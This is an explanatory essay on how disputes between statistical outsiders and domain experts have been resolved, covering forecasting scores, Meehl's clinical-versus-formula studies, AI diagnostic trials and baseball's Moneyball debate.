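# How disputes between quantitative outsiders and domain experts have been settled, and what this means for debates about AI risk

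## What these disputes are about and what it means to settle one

Disputes between quantitative outsiders and domain experts begin when people bring statistics, computer models or scored forecasts into a field where others have long practised. Bank lending had a short one. Loan officers used to judge each applicant partly on a personal impression of reliability. Statisticians offered a formula instead, which used only recorded facts about the applicant, and banks largely went over to the formula. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, count this as a clear improvement: decisions became faster and cheaper, and also fairer, because race and gender no longer swayed the officer. (Critics of credit scoring have since disputed the part about fairness.)

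Few such disputes go so smoothly. Doctors, baseball scouts, climate scientists, veterinarians and engineers have all faced outsiders with quantitative arguments, and some of those outsiders were badly wrong. The argument over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is similar in some ways.

A quantitative outsider is someone who enters a field with statistical or modeling methods but without its usual training or practical experience. A domain expert's authority comes from training and practice in the field. The same person can be either, depending on the question. A statistician who builds a credit formula is an outsider on lending but an expert on estimating default rates from past loans. An AI researcher knows how engineers train large models but may know no more than a newspaper reader about how governments would react to one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022,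 specialists and superforecasters estimated the same dangers. The superforecasters were generalists with top records in scored forecasting contests, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Each group could fairly call the other amateurs on part of the question.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) defines a field by its questions rather than by university department. On his account, people are experts only if they have enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it. Some questions draw on several fields. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and most disputes between outsiders and experts involve one.

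### Three senses of "settled"

People call a dispute settled when the answer becomes known, when the losing side changes its mind, or when practice changes. These don't have to happen together.

The chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or ease cancer. In randomized trials reported in 1979 and 1985, specialists at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. On the usual reading, the trials answered the question. Pauling never accepted that answer and accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, in a campaign paid for by makers of vitamin tablets. Brian Martin, who studies scientific controversies, also describes the reading that many sociologists of science would give, in which the Mayo researchers built the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work,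 and the argument stopped because Pauling's opponents denied him a platform and blocked further trials. That may well explain why the argument stopped when it did, but it isn't evidence that the vitamin works.

Geologists eventually settled their dispute over whether continents move. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, cites an account in which Cold War funding greatly expanded geophysical research, and the results reopened the question and then answered it. Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont observatory had dismissed the magnetic evidence from the sea floor as unreliable, but changed their minds in 1966 and 1967. Pellegrini cautions that observations are always somewhat ambiguous, so agreement is partly a social achievement even in a case like this.

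*Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects essays on how such arguments end, including one in which the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguishes resolution, closure and abandonment. In a resolution, the participants come to agree on the merits. In a closure, something other than the merits stops the argument, such as an authority's ruling or a funder's withdrawal. In an abandonment, people lose interest or die, and the question stays open. (Other writers use "closure" for any ending.) McMullin's terms describe how the arguing stopped, while the three senses of "settled" describe what was different afterwards, so a dispute needs to be described in both ways.

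Closing a dispute can change practice overnight without adding any knowledge. Astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, and American psychiatrists voted in 1974 to uphold the removal of homosexuality from their list of disorders. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, which compares the two decisions, argues that voting is less scandalous than it sounds, because scientists do something similar when they review grants and manuscripts. The real problem is voting by a deadline that has nothing to do with whether there is enough evidence.

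Biology has the best examples of disputes that were abandoned. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held that new animal species arise almost only when geography separates populations. Theorists later showed that species could also split without separation, under broader conditions than people had supposed, and biologists found actual cases using genetic methods. The debate then shifted to how often this happens, and it has been fading since. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, argue that disputes about how often each of several causes operates usually go this way. Biologists rarely learn the frequency, but they learn a good deal about when each cause operates.

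Engelhardt and Caplan chose four public controversies as case studies: the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality, workplace safety standards and nuclear power. In all four, people argued about more than facts. Two engineers can agree on the chance of a reactor accident and still disagree about whether to build the reactor, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

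### The vocabulary of prediction

The factual part is very often about predictions. The base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 4 of every 100 past borrowers defaulted, the base rate of default is 4%. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone has chosen as comparable. If a loan applicant is self-employed, and 12 of every 100 self-employed borrowers defaulted, the base rate for that class is 12%. If a recession has just begun, either class may be a poor comparison. The bank cannot calculate which class is the right one, and experts and outsiders tend to disagree about the choice. The expert objects that the present case is different, and the outsider replies that people always think so.

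A naive forecast is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a skilled forecaster should beat. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone takes little skill. If about 4% of applicants default, a loan officer who answers "4%" for every applicant is well calibrated but does not help tell applicants apart.

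A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what would happen under stated assumptions. "Six percent of these loans will default" is a forecast. "Six percent would default if unemployment reached 9%" is a projection, and if unemployment stays at 5%, a low default rate does not refute it. Critics sometimes treat a projection as a failed forecast, and modelers sometimes clarify that a figure was a projection only after the public has acted on it as a forecast.

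A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had acted differently, and nobody can observe it. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Likewise, if a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, those who gave the warning and those who dismissed it can both claim to have been right.

### Scoring two forecasters

The Brier score puts a number on a forecaster's record. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all *N* questions:

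Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on five invented questions.

| Question | Happened? | A's probability | A's squared gap | B's probability | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Government loses a by-election | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
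| Oil passes $100 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Ceasefire lasts the year | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Prime minister resigns | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.186** | | **0.094** |

A came closer than B on four of the five questions but scored worse overall, because squaring the errors gives confident mistakes extra weight. Both beat a forecaster who knew only that such events happen 40% of the time and answered 40% to every question, for a score of 0.24. But with only five questions, a single outcome can reverse the ranking. If the ceasefire had held, A would have scored 0.006 and B 0.134.

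In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the journalist Tim Harford (2026) explains an accuracy index on which perfect foresight earns 100 and constant 50% answers earn 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the average ordinary forecaster 62.8. Someone would score 68.9 by assigning a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which gives a Brier score of about 0.097. So even the best human forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. Harford also warns against comparing scores across different sets of questions, because it is much easier to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia in 2030.

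The score for a single rare event is almost no help in judging which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. Both expect a quiet year, and if they get one, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. An observer who began with equal trust in the two should then give the 1% forecaster only a 52% chance of being the one who is right, rising to 72% after ten quiet years. If the disaster comes in the first year, the scores are 0.98 and 0.81, both terrible.

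Small yearly risks accumulate in ways that people misjudge. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) give the rule in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If the chance is *f* in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add the yearly figures get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Two people can therefore agree on the yearly risk and still disagree about the risk over a century.

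### When a practitioner's intuition deserves trust

Scoring predictions requires knowing the outcomes, and often a decision cannot wait for them. Kahneman and Klein, who started as opponents, worked together on how to know beforehand whose judgment to trust. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt certain. Paul Meehl's 1954 comparison of clinicians with statistical formulas helped him make sense of the experience, and he went on to spend his career documenting errors of intuition.

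When Klein studied fire commanders, he expected them to weigh two options against each other. He found that they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests turned positive. The nurses could not explain how at first, but careful questioning brought out the signs they were using. Some of these signs were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

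The two men expected to disagree and mostly did not. They concluded that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored from experience. It deserves trust where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and caring for sick infants meet these conditions. Predicting share prices does not, because any public cue would already have moved the price. An environment can be regular and still uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician seemed able to foresee which patients on the ward would get typhoid, but he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, and so passed on the disease.

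An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is good, because good and bad intuitions feel the same. One expert may have both kinds. Auditors can be reliable on accounts receivable and weak on signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical of professionals.

They also set conditions for the statistician. A formula needs the right variables, an outcome that someone can measure reliably, a body of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and circumstances that will not change so much that it becomes obsolete. An outsider who cannot meet these conditions has no better claim to trust than an expert without feedback.

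Kahneman and Klein's paper is a loose example of an adversarial collaboration. In the strict sense, this is a joint study by people who disagree, with the questions and tests agreed beforehand, and Kahneman and Klein had not agreed on any tests. They did find the crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's view of the main issue, and it concerned the environment more than the expert. But they could not offer a quick way to find out how regular an environment is. They illustrate the difficulty with Tetlock's first study of political forecasting, which took about fifteen years.

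### Political experts and their forecasts

In the 1980s, as Harford tells it, Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields on questions one to five years ahead. They also had trouble beating a naive forecast from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

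Readers then overstated the finding. The popular version is that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and Harford still wrote in October 2026 that they barely beat the chimps. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock and colleagues reject both versions, because the experts did beat the chimps and the book had no data that bore directly on whether forecasts beyond five years are futile.

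In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. Specialists had been more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

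The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and hurried forecasters. It also covers only subjects that change slowly. Its results still refute the claim that long-range political forecasting must always fail, but they don't show how large the specialists' advantage is. The split between topics fits part of Kahneman and Klein's test, since a bomb program takes years and leaves traces that a trained person can read, although nobody gets prompt feedback on a 25-year forecast.

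### Trespassing

Tetlock asked his outsiders for their judgments, but Ballantyne worries about outsiders who volunteer theirs. His main example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the competence for it, is Pauling. Ballantyne argues that an expert with a view on a hybridized question has reason to lower her confidence when she realizes that another field has relevant evidence or skills she lacks, unless she can offer a defence. She might show that the other field has nothing to contribute, as with astrology, that her own field provides conclusive evidence, or that her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. Outsiders are quick to call a field worthless and bad at telling when it is, and the debate would probably be over if anyone had conclusive evidence.

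Quantitative outsiders nearly always rely on their skills carrying over to the new field, because a regression works the same way on hospital records as on baseball statistics. Skills sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those first taught how water bends light needed fewer shots when the experimenters changed the depth. But the lesson covered the principle that the new task depended on. Ballantyne also points out that skill does not replace missing evidence. A statistician may analyze a hospital's diagnoses faultlessly without knowing why its doctors write one diagnosis when they suspect another.

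The replies to Ballantyne differ in how much they concede to the outsider. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking seriously the existing shape of the debate. The economist Noah Smith objects to the trespassing metaphor itself. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, he asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair question when the insiders' judgment is in dispute.

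Ballantyne's rule is most useful before anyone has checked the outsider's claim. He accepts that people may investigate another field's questions and objects only when they hold confident answers to them. A trial or a run of scored forecasts can justify such confidence, even though a degree in another subject cannot. In the early 1970s, Pauling's lack of medical training was a reasonable ground for doubting him about cancer, but after 1985 the trials were a much better one.

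## Clinicians and statistical formulas

Kahneman made sense of his failures as an army assessor with the help of *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a short book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl asked whether a clinician or a fixed formula, given the same facts about a patient, better predicts what will happen to that patient. Although he treated patients himself, he argued the outsiders' case, since anyone who could add could apply the formulas without training in psychiatry.

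The comparisons had begun a generation earlier. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 released prisoners. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, crime and earlier offenses, and counted how many of them experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they were undecided about many of the men. Meehl and William Grove, a colleague at Minnesota, knew of no earlier comparison when they reviewed this history in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). By 1954 there were about 20. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, although Meehl had at first counted one as a win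 for the clinicians because of a statistical mistake in the original study.

### Collecting facts and combining them

To make a prediction about a person, someone has to collect facts by interviewing, testing or examining, and then a person or a formula has to combine them. Meehl's finding is about the second step. A skilled interviewer may well notice things that a questionnaire misses, and a formula can use those observations.

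In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict which patients would improve. The items were ratings from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, not test scores, and some were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character in Freud's sense. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists' predictions about 45%. The treatment staff also judged the outcomes, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score. Psychiatric judgment therefore supplied useful information, but much of its value was lost when the psychiatrists combined it in their heads.

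Having more information did not make the experts more accurate than the formulas either. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counselors with a formula that predicted students' grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors had both numbers, scores from several more tests, an eight-page form the student had filled out, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

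### A worked rule

In a shortened version of Burgess's method, with invented numbers, a prisoner gets one point for each of five facts: no earlier conviction, age over 30, a steady job before arrest, a home to return to, and no punishment in prison during the past year. The forecast is the share of past parolees with the same score who broke parole.

| Points | Past parolees | Broke parole | Rate |
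|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 4 | 250 | 30 | 12% |
| 3 | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| 0 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **280** | **28%** |

A 35-year-old first offender with a home to go to, but no steady job and a recent punishment, scores 3, so the forecast is a 25% chance of violation. If the parole board needs a yes or no, the rule predicts a violation for anyone with 0 or 1 points. This is correct for 90 of the 150 men it expects to fail and 660 of the other 850, or 750 in all. Predicting that nobody will break parole is correct for 720, so the rule adds little to yes-or-no forecasts. But the table also separates the men with a 5% risk from those with a 70% risk, which improves the Brier score from 0.202, for forecasting 28% for everyone, to 0.171. A proper test would use new parolees, because a rule usually looks a little better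 on the cases used to build it.

### The evidence since 1954

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons. Grove and four colleagues pooled them in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). They searched for every English-language study since the 1920s in which people and a formula predicted the same outcomes in health or human behavior. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects including diagnosis, recovery from cancer, parole violations, success in pilot training, business failures and football results.

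Grove and colleagues included a study only if the clinicians and the formula made predictions about the same people and the formula used no information that the clinicians lacked. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. Grove and colleagues also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge hard cases while the formula had to cover everyone. They converted the results to a common scale, took the median gap between clinician and formula in each study, and counted a study for one side only if that gap was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

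Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 of the 136 studies, clinicians in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. In the 2000 paper, Grove and colleagues found that formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of studies and clinicians in 6–16%, depending on the analysis. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

"Formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary, because ties were as common as wins. Grove and Meehl would count a tie in the formula's favor because the formula usually costs less. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they admit that the clinician is sometimes cheaper. In the 1990s a computer report on a patient's answers to a standard personality questionnaire cost about $30, and most clinicians could interpret the answers in 10 to 40 minutes for less.

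Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better than formulas, but found none. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. That explanation is plausible for 8 studies out of 136, but less so if the share was 16%, or about 22 studies. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference.

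Later reviews also found that formulas generally did better. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covered only mental health practitioners, and in its most rigorous studies formulas were 13% more accurate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger et al., 2013) pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions and measured how well each method's predictions correlated with later results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, formulas reached 0.44 and expert judgment 0.28, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information. For grades, formulas reached 0.58 and experts 0.48. For other academic results, such as finishing a degree, the two were almost equal. Under the strictest correction for the advantage a formula has on the data it was fitted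 to, the gap closed for two of the five outcomes.

The main reason formulas do better seems to be that people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who judged from questionnaire results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best reproduced that clinician's judgments. All 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula applies the same policy every time. The gain was small, but it appeared again in 15 studies of various tasks. Kuncel and colleagues add that the part of expert judgments that a formula doesn't reproduce usually predicts almost nothing.

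### The clinicians' objections

Meehl himself supplied the best objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a sociologist's formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and the sociologist then learns that X is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Keeping the 84% estimate would be absurd. Clinicians argue that their patients' lives are full of such facts. Each is too rare for a formula to include, but together they could affect many patients.

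Grove and Meehl reply that a clinician who accepts the formula's prediction is exactly as accurate as the formula, so the clinician can do better only by being right more than half the time when overruling it. Clinicians in the studies generally did not do better, so their overrulings generally cannot have been right that often. Clinicians miss this because they remember the cases where they could have corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the cases where using the formula would have corrected theirs. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that it will keep someone at home. A parole board that trusts a prisoner's religious conversion has to guess both whether it is sincere and whether it will keep him out of trouble.

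They do concede that some overrulings may be worthwhile. Suppose the rule is right about 750 of the 1,000 parolees, and a psychiatrist disagrees with it in 100 cases. In ten of these the psychiatrist knows of a real "broken leg" and is right nine times. In the other 90 the psychiatrist has only weighed the same facts differently, and is right 35 times. The psychiatrist is then right about 738 parolees in total, fewer than the rule, but would be right about 758 by overruling it only in the ten "broken leg" cases. The best policy would then be to follow the formula and overrule it rarely, for reasons as clear as a broken leg. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether clinicians can do this.

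Clinicians also say that statistics describe groups, while a patient is an individual. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds would matter to the prisoner even though there is only one turn. Grove and Meehl accept that it is hard to choose a reference class for a patient, as it is for a loan applicant. The usual advice is to take the narrowest class that still has enough cases, but nobody can say exactly how many are enough.

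The ethical objection to formulas is that they treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl reply that caring for someone means making the decision most likely to help, so a clinician who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings first. That is a good answer for a patient choosing a treatment, but a prisoner refused parole may also want an explanation and someone to hear an appeal, and a formula's accuracy has no bearing on that.

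Other critics called the comparisons unfair because clinicians in the studies had never learned from their mistakes. Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, but they still did much worse than a simple formula with equal weights. Statisticians can also use feedback to improve a formula. Some clinicians objected that a formula from another hospital might not suit their patients. That can happen, but a clerk could check by counting the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The clinicians had seldom checked their own judgments even that much.

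These studies are still limited, because a researcher had already chosen the question and assembled the facts. On a hospital ward, someone first has to notice that there is a question and decide what to find out.

### What changed in practice

By 1996 the answer to Meehl's question was about as well established as any finding in social science, but Grove and Meehl thought that only a minority of practitioners accepted it. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues found that overall judgment was still the most common way to choose among job candidates.

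Formulas changed practice more in some fields than in others. Banks adopted credit formulas. Life insurers follow a strong statistical finding even when the doctor who examined the applicant disagrees. Medicine adopted formulas mostly as short scores that staff can add up at the bedside. The best known is the Apgar score of the 1950s, which rates newborns on five signs. Doctors usually treat such scores as advice and still make the decision themselves.

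Grove and Meehl blame the delay on fear for jobs, professional pride, attachment to theories, dislike of computers and, above all, poor scientific training. They offer no data for this, and they were not neutral. Less personal reasons probably mattered too. For many decisions no formula existed, and where one did, it often only matched the clinician. Lack of feedback may have mattered most, since a psychologist who makes a bad prognosis may never hear what became of the patient, while a bank that lends badly sees the losses. This would explain why lenders and insurers changed first, though nobody seems to have tested it.

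### AI diagnosis

Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, remove one of these obstacles. They can read a patient's notes as written, so nobody has to build a separate formula for each question. They are not quite formulas in Meehl's sense, because they can give different answers when given the same notes twice.

Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on difficult teaching cases for more than 65 years. In an April 2026 study in *Science*, summarized by Medical Brief, Peter Brodeur and colleagues also used randomly selected emergency patients at a large hospital. They compared second opinions from doctors with those from a preview version of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. They graded the diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms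 doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%. The model worked only from written records, as Smithsonian magazine noted, so the test was close to Meehl's original question, with hospital staff collecting the facts and the machine combining them. The study is also better evidence than most, because the emergency patients were real and the researchers had not picked them for being interesting.

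Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, also collects much of the information. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), its developers, Nori, Daswani and colleagues, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the AI starts with a short summary, then asks questions or orders tests. A separate model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. The researchers compare the final diagnosis with the published one. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. It revises its working theories as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

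In the version published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, and generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Both comparisons are in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

These gaps are far larger than the 10% average in the older literature. They show that an AI system can decide which facts to ask for, as well as combine the facts it receives. Deciding what to ask is a good part of the work that Meehl's finding had left to the clinician.

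The simulation is still much simpler than a hospital. The Gatekeeper gives clear written answers, while real patients forget things, leave things out, contradict themselves, and need to be physically examined. Every journal case has a definite and usually rare diagnosis, so those cases cannot show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a disease in someone with a passing complaint. The emergency cases partly address this problem. The physicians were generalists, who in practice would refer many of the journal cases to specialists, and a comparison with specialists might give quite different results.

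Also, a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. The simulation did not measure whether it did, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) pointed out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose researchers also took part in the April study.

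## Baseball scouts and statistical analysts

Until about 2000, professional baseball clubs chose and paid players largely on the judgment of scouts, who travel to watch games and write reports. If lenders gave up personal impressions sooner than psychologists because they could see their losses, baseball should have changed early too, since a club plays 162 games a season and newspapers have printed detailed player statistics since the nineteenth century. One possible reason it didn't is that a club that pays for the wrong skills falls behind only when a rival stops making the same mistake, whereas a bank loses money on a bad loan whatever other banks do.

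Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003) describes how the Oakland Athletics, under their general manager, Billy Beane, used statistics to find good players whom other clubs underpaid. In 2002 they won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, who spent about three times as much on players. Analysts and scouts disagreed about whether clubs paid established players for the wrong skills, and about whether statistics or scouts better predict which young players will succeed. The analysts had a stronger case on pay than on young players, so the popular version of the story, in which they simply beat the scouts, is incomplete.

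### What scouts grade and what analysts count

A baseball team scores by moving its batters around four bases. A batter can reach base by hitting the ball, or by a "walk", which the umpire awards after four badly aimed pitches. A team's turn at bat ends after three outs, and it normally gets nine turns, so it has 27 outs in which to score.

Scouts generally rate batters from 20 to 80 on five "tools", which Baseball Reference's *Scouting report* lists as hitting for average, hitting for power, fielding, arm strength and running. In theory 50 is average and every 10 points is one standard deviation, so about one player in six should grade above 60. Some scouts care more about character. John Sanders of the Los Angeles Dodgers looked for preparation, concentration and self-confidence, according to Sports Illustrated's *Political soothsayer Silver shares his musing on sports, stats, more* (2012).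 The article is about Nate Silver, who forecast baseball before he forecast elections and interviewed Sanders for a book.

The best-known outsider was Bill James, who began publishing an annual *Baseball Abstract* in 1977 while working as a night watchman at a cannery in Kansas. He asked which statistics correlate with scoring runs and winning games. Batting average, the traditional measure of a hitter, is hits divided by at-bats. It ignores walks, which don't count as at-bats, and it counts a one-base hit the same as a home run, which is worth four bases.

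On-base percentage measures how often a batter reaches base, and slugging percentage measures how many bases the batter gains per at-bat. An invented player with 500 at-bats, 80 walks and 130 hits (85 singles, 25 doubles, 2 triples and 18 home runs) would gain 85 + 50 + 6 + 72 = 213 bases from those hits.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batting average | 130 / 500 | .260 |
| On-base percentage | (130 + 80) / (500 + 80) | .362 |
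| Slugging percentage | 213 / 500 | .426 |

(The official on-base formula has small extra terms, such as times when a pitch hits the batter. They are zero here.)

If the same player had drawn only 30 walks, batting average and slugging percentage would not change, but on-base percentage would fall to 160 / 530, or .302. The player makes 370 outs either way, so the 50 extra walks put runners on base without using up any of the team's outs. James estimated the runs a batter creates by multiplying times on base by total bases, then dividing by at-bats plus walks. His formula gives 77 runs with 80 walks and 64 with 30. By a common rule of thumb, ten extra runs are worth about one win, so a scout or manager who looked only at batting average would miss a difference of more than one win a season.

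### Did clubs pay for the wrong skills?

In *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, the economists Hakes and Sauer (2006) tested Lewis's story on data from 1999 to 2004. They related each team's share of wins to the on-base and slugging percentages of its own batters and of its opponents, using regressions, which estimate how much an outcome changes with one factor when the others stay the same. One point (.001) of on-base percentage was associated with more than twice as many extra wins as one point of slugging.

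To find out what clubs paid for, they related players' salaries to the same two percentages in the previous season, adjusting for playing time, position and bargaining rights. Bargaining rights matter because a club controls a young player for about six seasons, after which the player can become a "free agent" and sign with any club.

A point of on-base percentage adds more to a team's wins than a point of slugging, but through 2003 clubs paid more for the point of slugging. In 2004, the season after *Moneyball* came out, they paid more for on-base percentage. Hakes and Sauer concluded that Oakland had profited from a real mistake in how clubs paid players, and that the mistake disappeared as knowledge of it spread.

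The evidence that the market corrected itself comes from a single season and has not held up well. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Replication and Cross-Validation*, Audette (2020) reproduced Hakes and Sauer's results for the original period but found that the correction no longer held in later seasons.

Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, looked only at hitters who signed new contracts as free agents. They found no lasting change after 2003 in how closely pay followed on-base percentage. Pay rose for hitters who gained more bases per hit, but they attribute this to ordinary market adjustment. In their view, clubs paid hitters efficiently before and after *Moneyball* was published, so there was no mistake for Oakland to exploit.

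New contracts are probably a better guide to market price than all salaries. In any season, many players earn salaries they agreed to years earlier or had little power to negotiate, so a sudden jump across all salaries in 2004 looks at least partly like chance. But few players sign as free agents each winter, so a modest or brief change in price would be hard to detect among them.

A third challenge is that slugging percentages vary more than on-base percentages, so one point of slugging is a smaller difference relative to the usual variation. Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, used data from 1989 to 2018 and reproduced Hakes and Sauer's pattern when they compared the skills point for point. When they measured each skill in standard deviations, slugging contributed more to winning than on-base percentage did, both before and after 2003. Clubs paid more for slugging until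 2003 and about the same for both afterwards. Yashiki and Nakazono suspect that *Moneyball* made clubs underpay power hitters.

The comparison in points is more useful than they allow, because a club choosing between two hitters needs to know what each extra point costs and how many wins it brings. But their result does count against the idea, which many readers took from the book, that getting on base matters more than power. Together, these studies give fair but disputed evidence that clubs underpaid for on-base skill before 2003, and little evidence that the book fixed this.

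Oakland's cheap success had other causes. The 2002 team had three excellent young starting pitchers and the league's most valuable player, the shortstop Miguel Tejada. The club had signed all four as amateurs, and it could pay them little because they were not yet free agents.

### Who picks young players better?

Clubs train their prospects in the minor leagues, and only 13.6% of players who entered them from 2006 to 2008 ever reached the major leagues, according to figures cited by the sports site The Ringer (2019). The site also obtained more than 73,000 reports that Cincinnati Reds scouts wrote between 1991 and 2003, which offer a rare chance to check scouts' predictions against players' careers.

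Scouts' overall grades for amateurs correlated at only 0.10 to 0.15 with how much the players later contributed or how long their careers lasted. Expert judgments of job candidates reached 0.28 in the review by Kuncel and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to the scouts, who were predicting events many years away and often wrote no report on players they disliked, an omission that tends to lower the correlation. Still, two scouts who graded the same amateur agreed only weakly.

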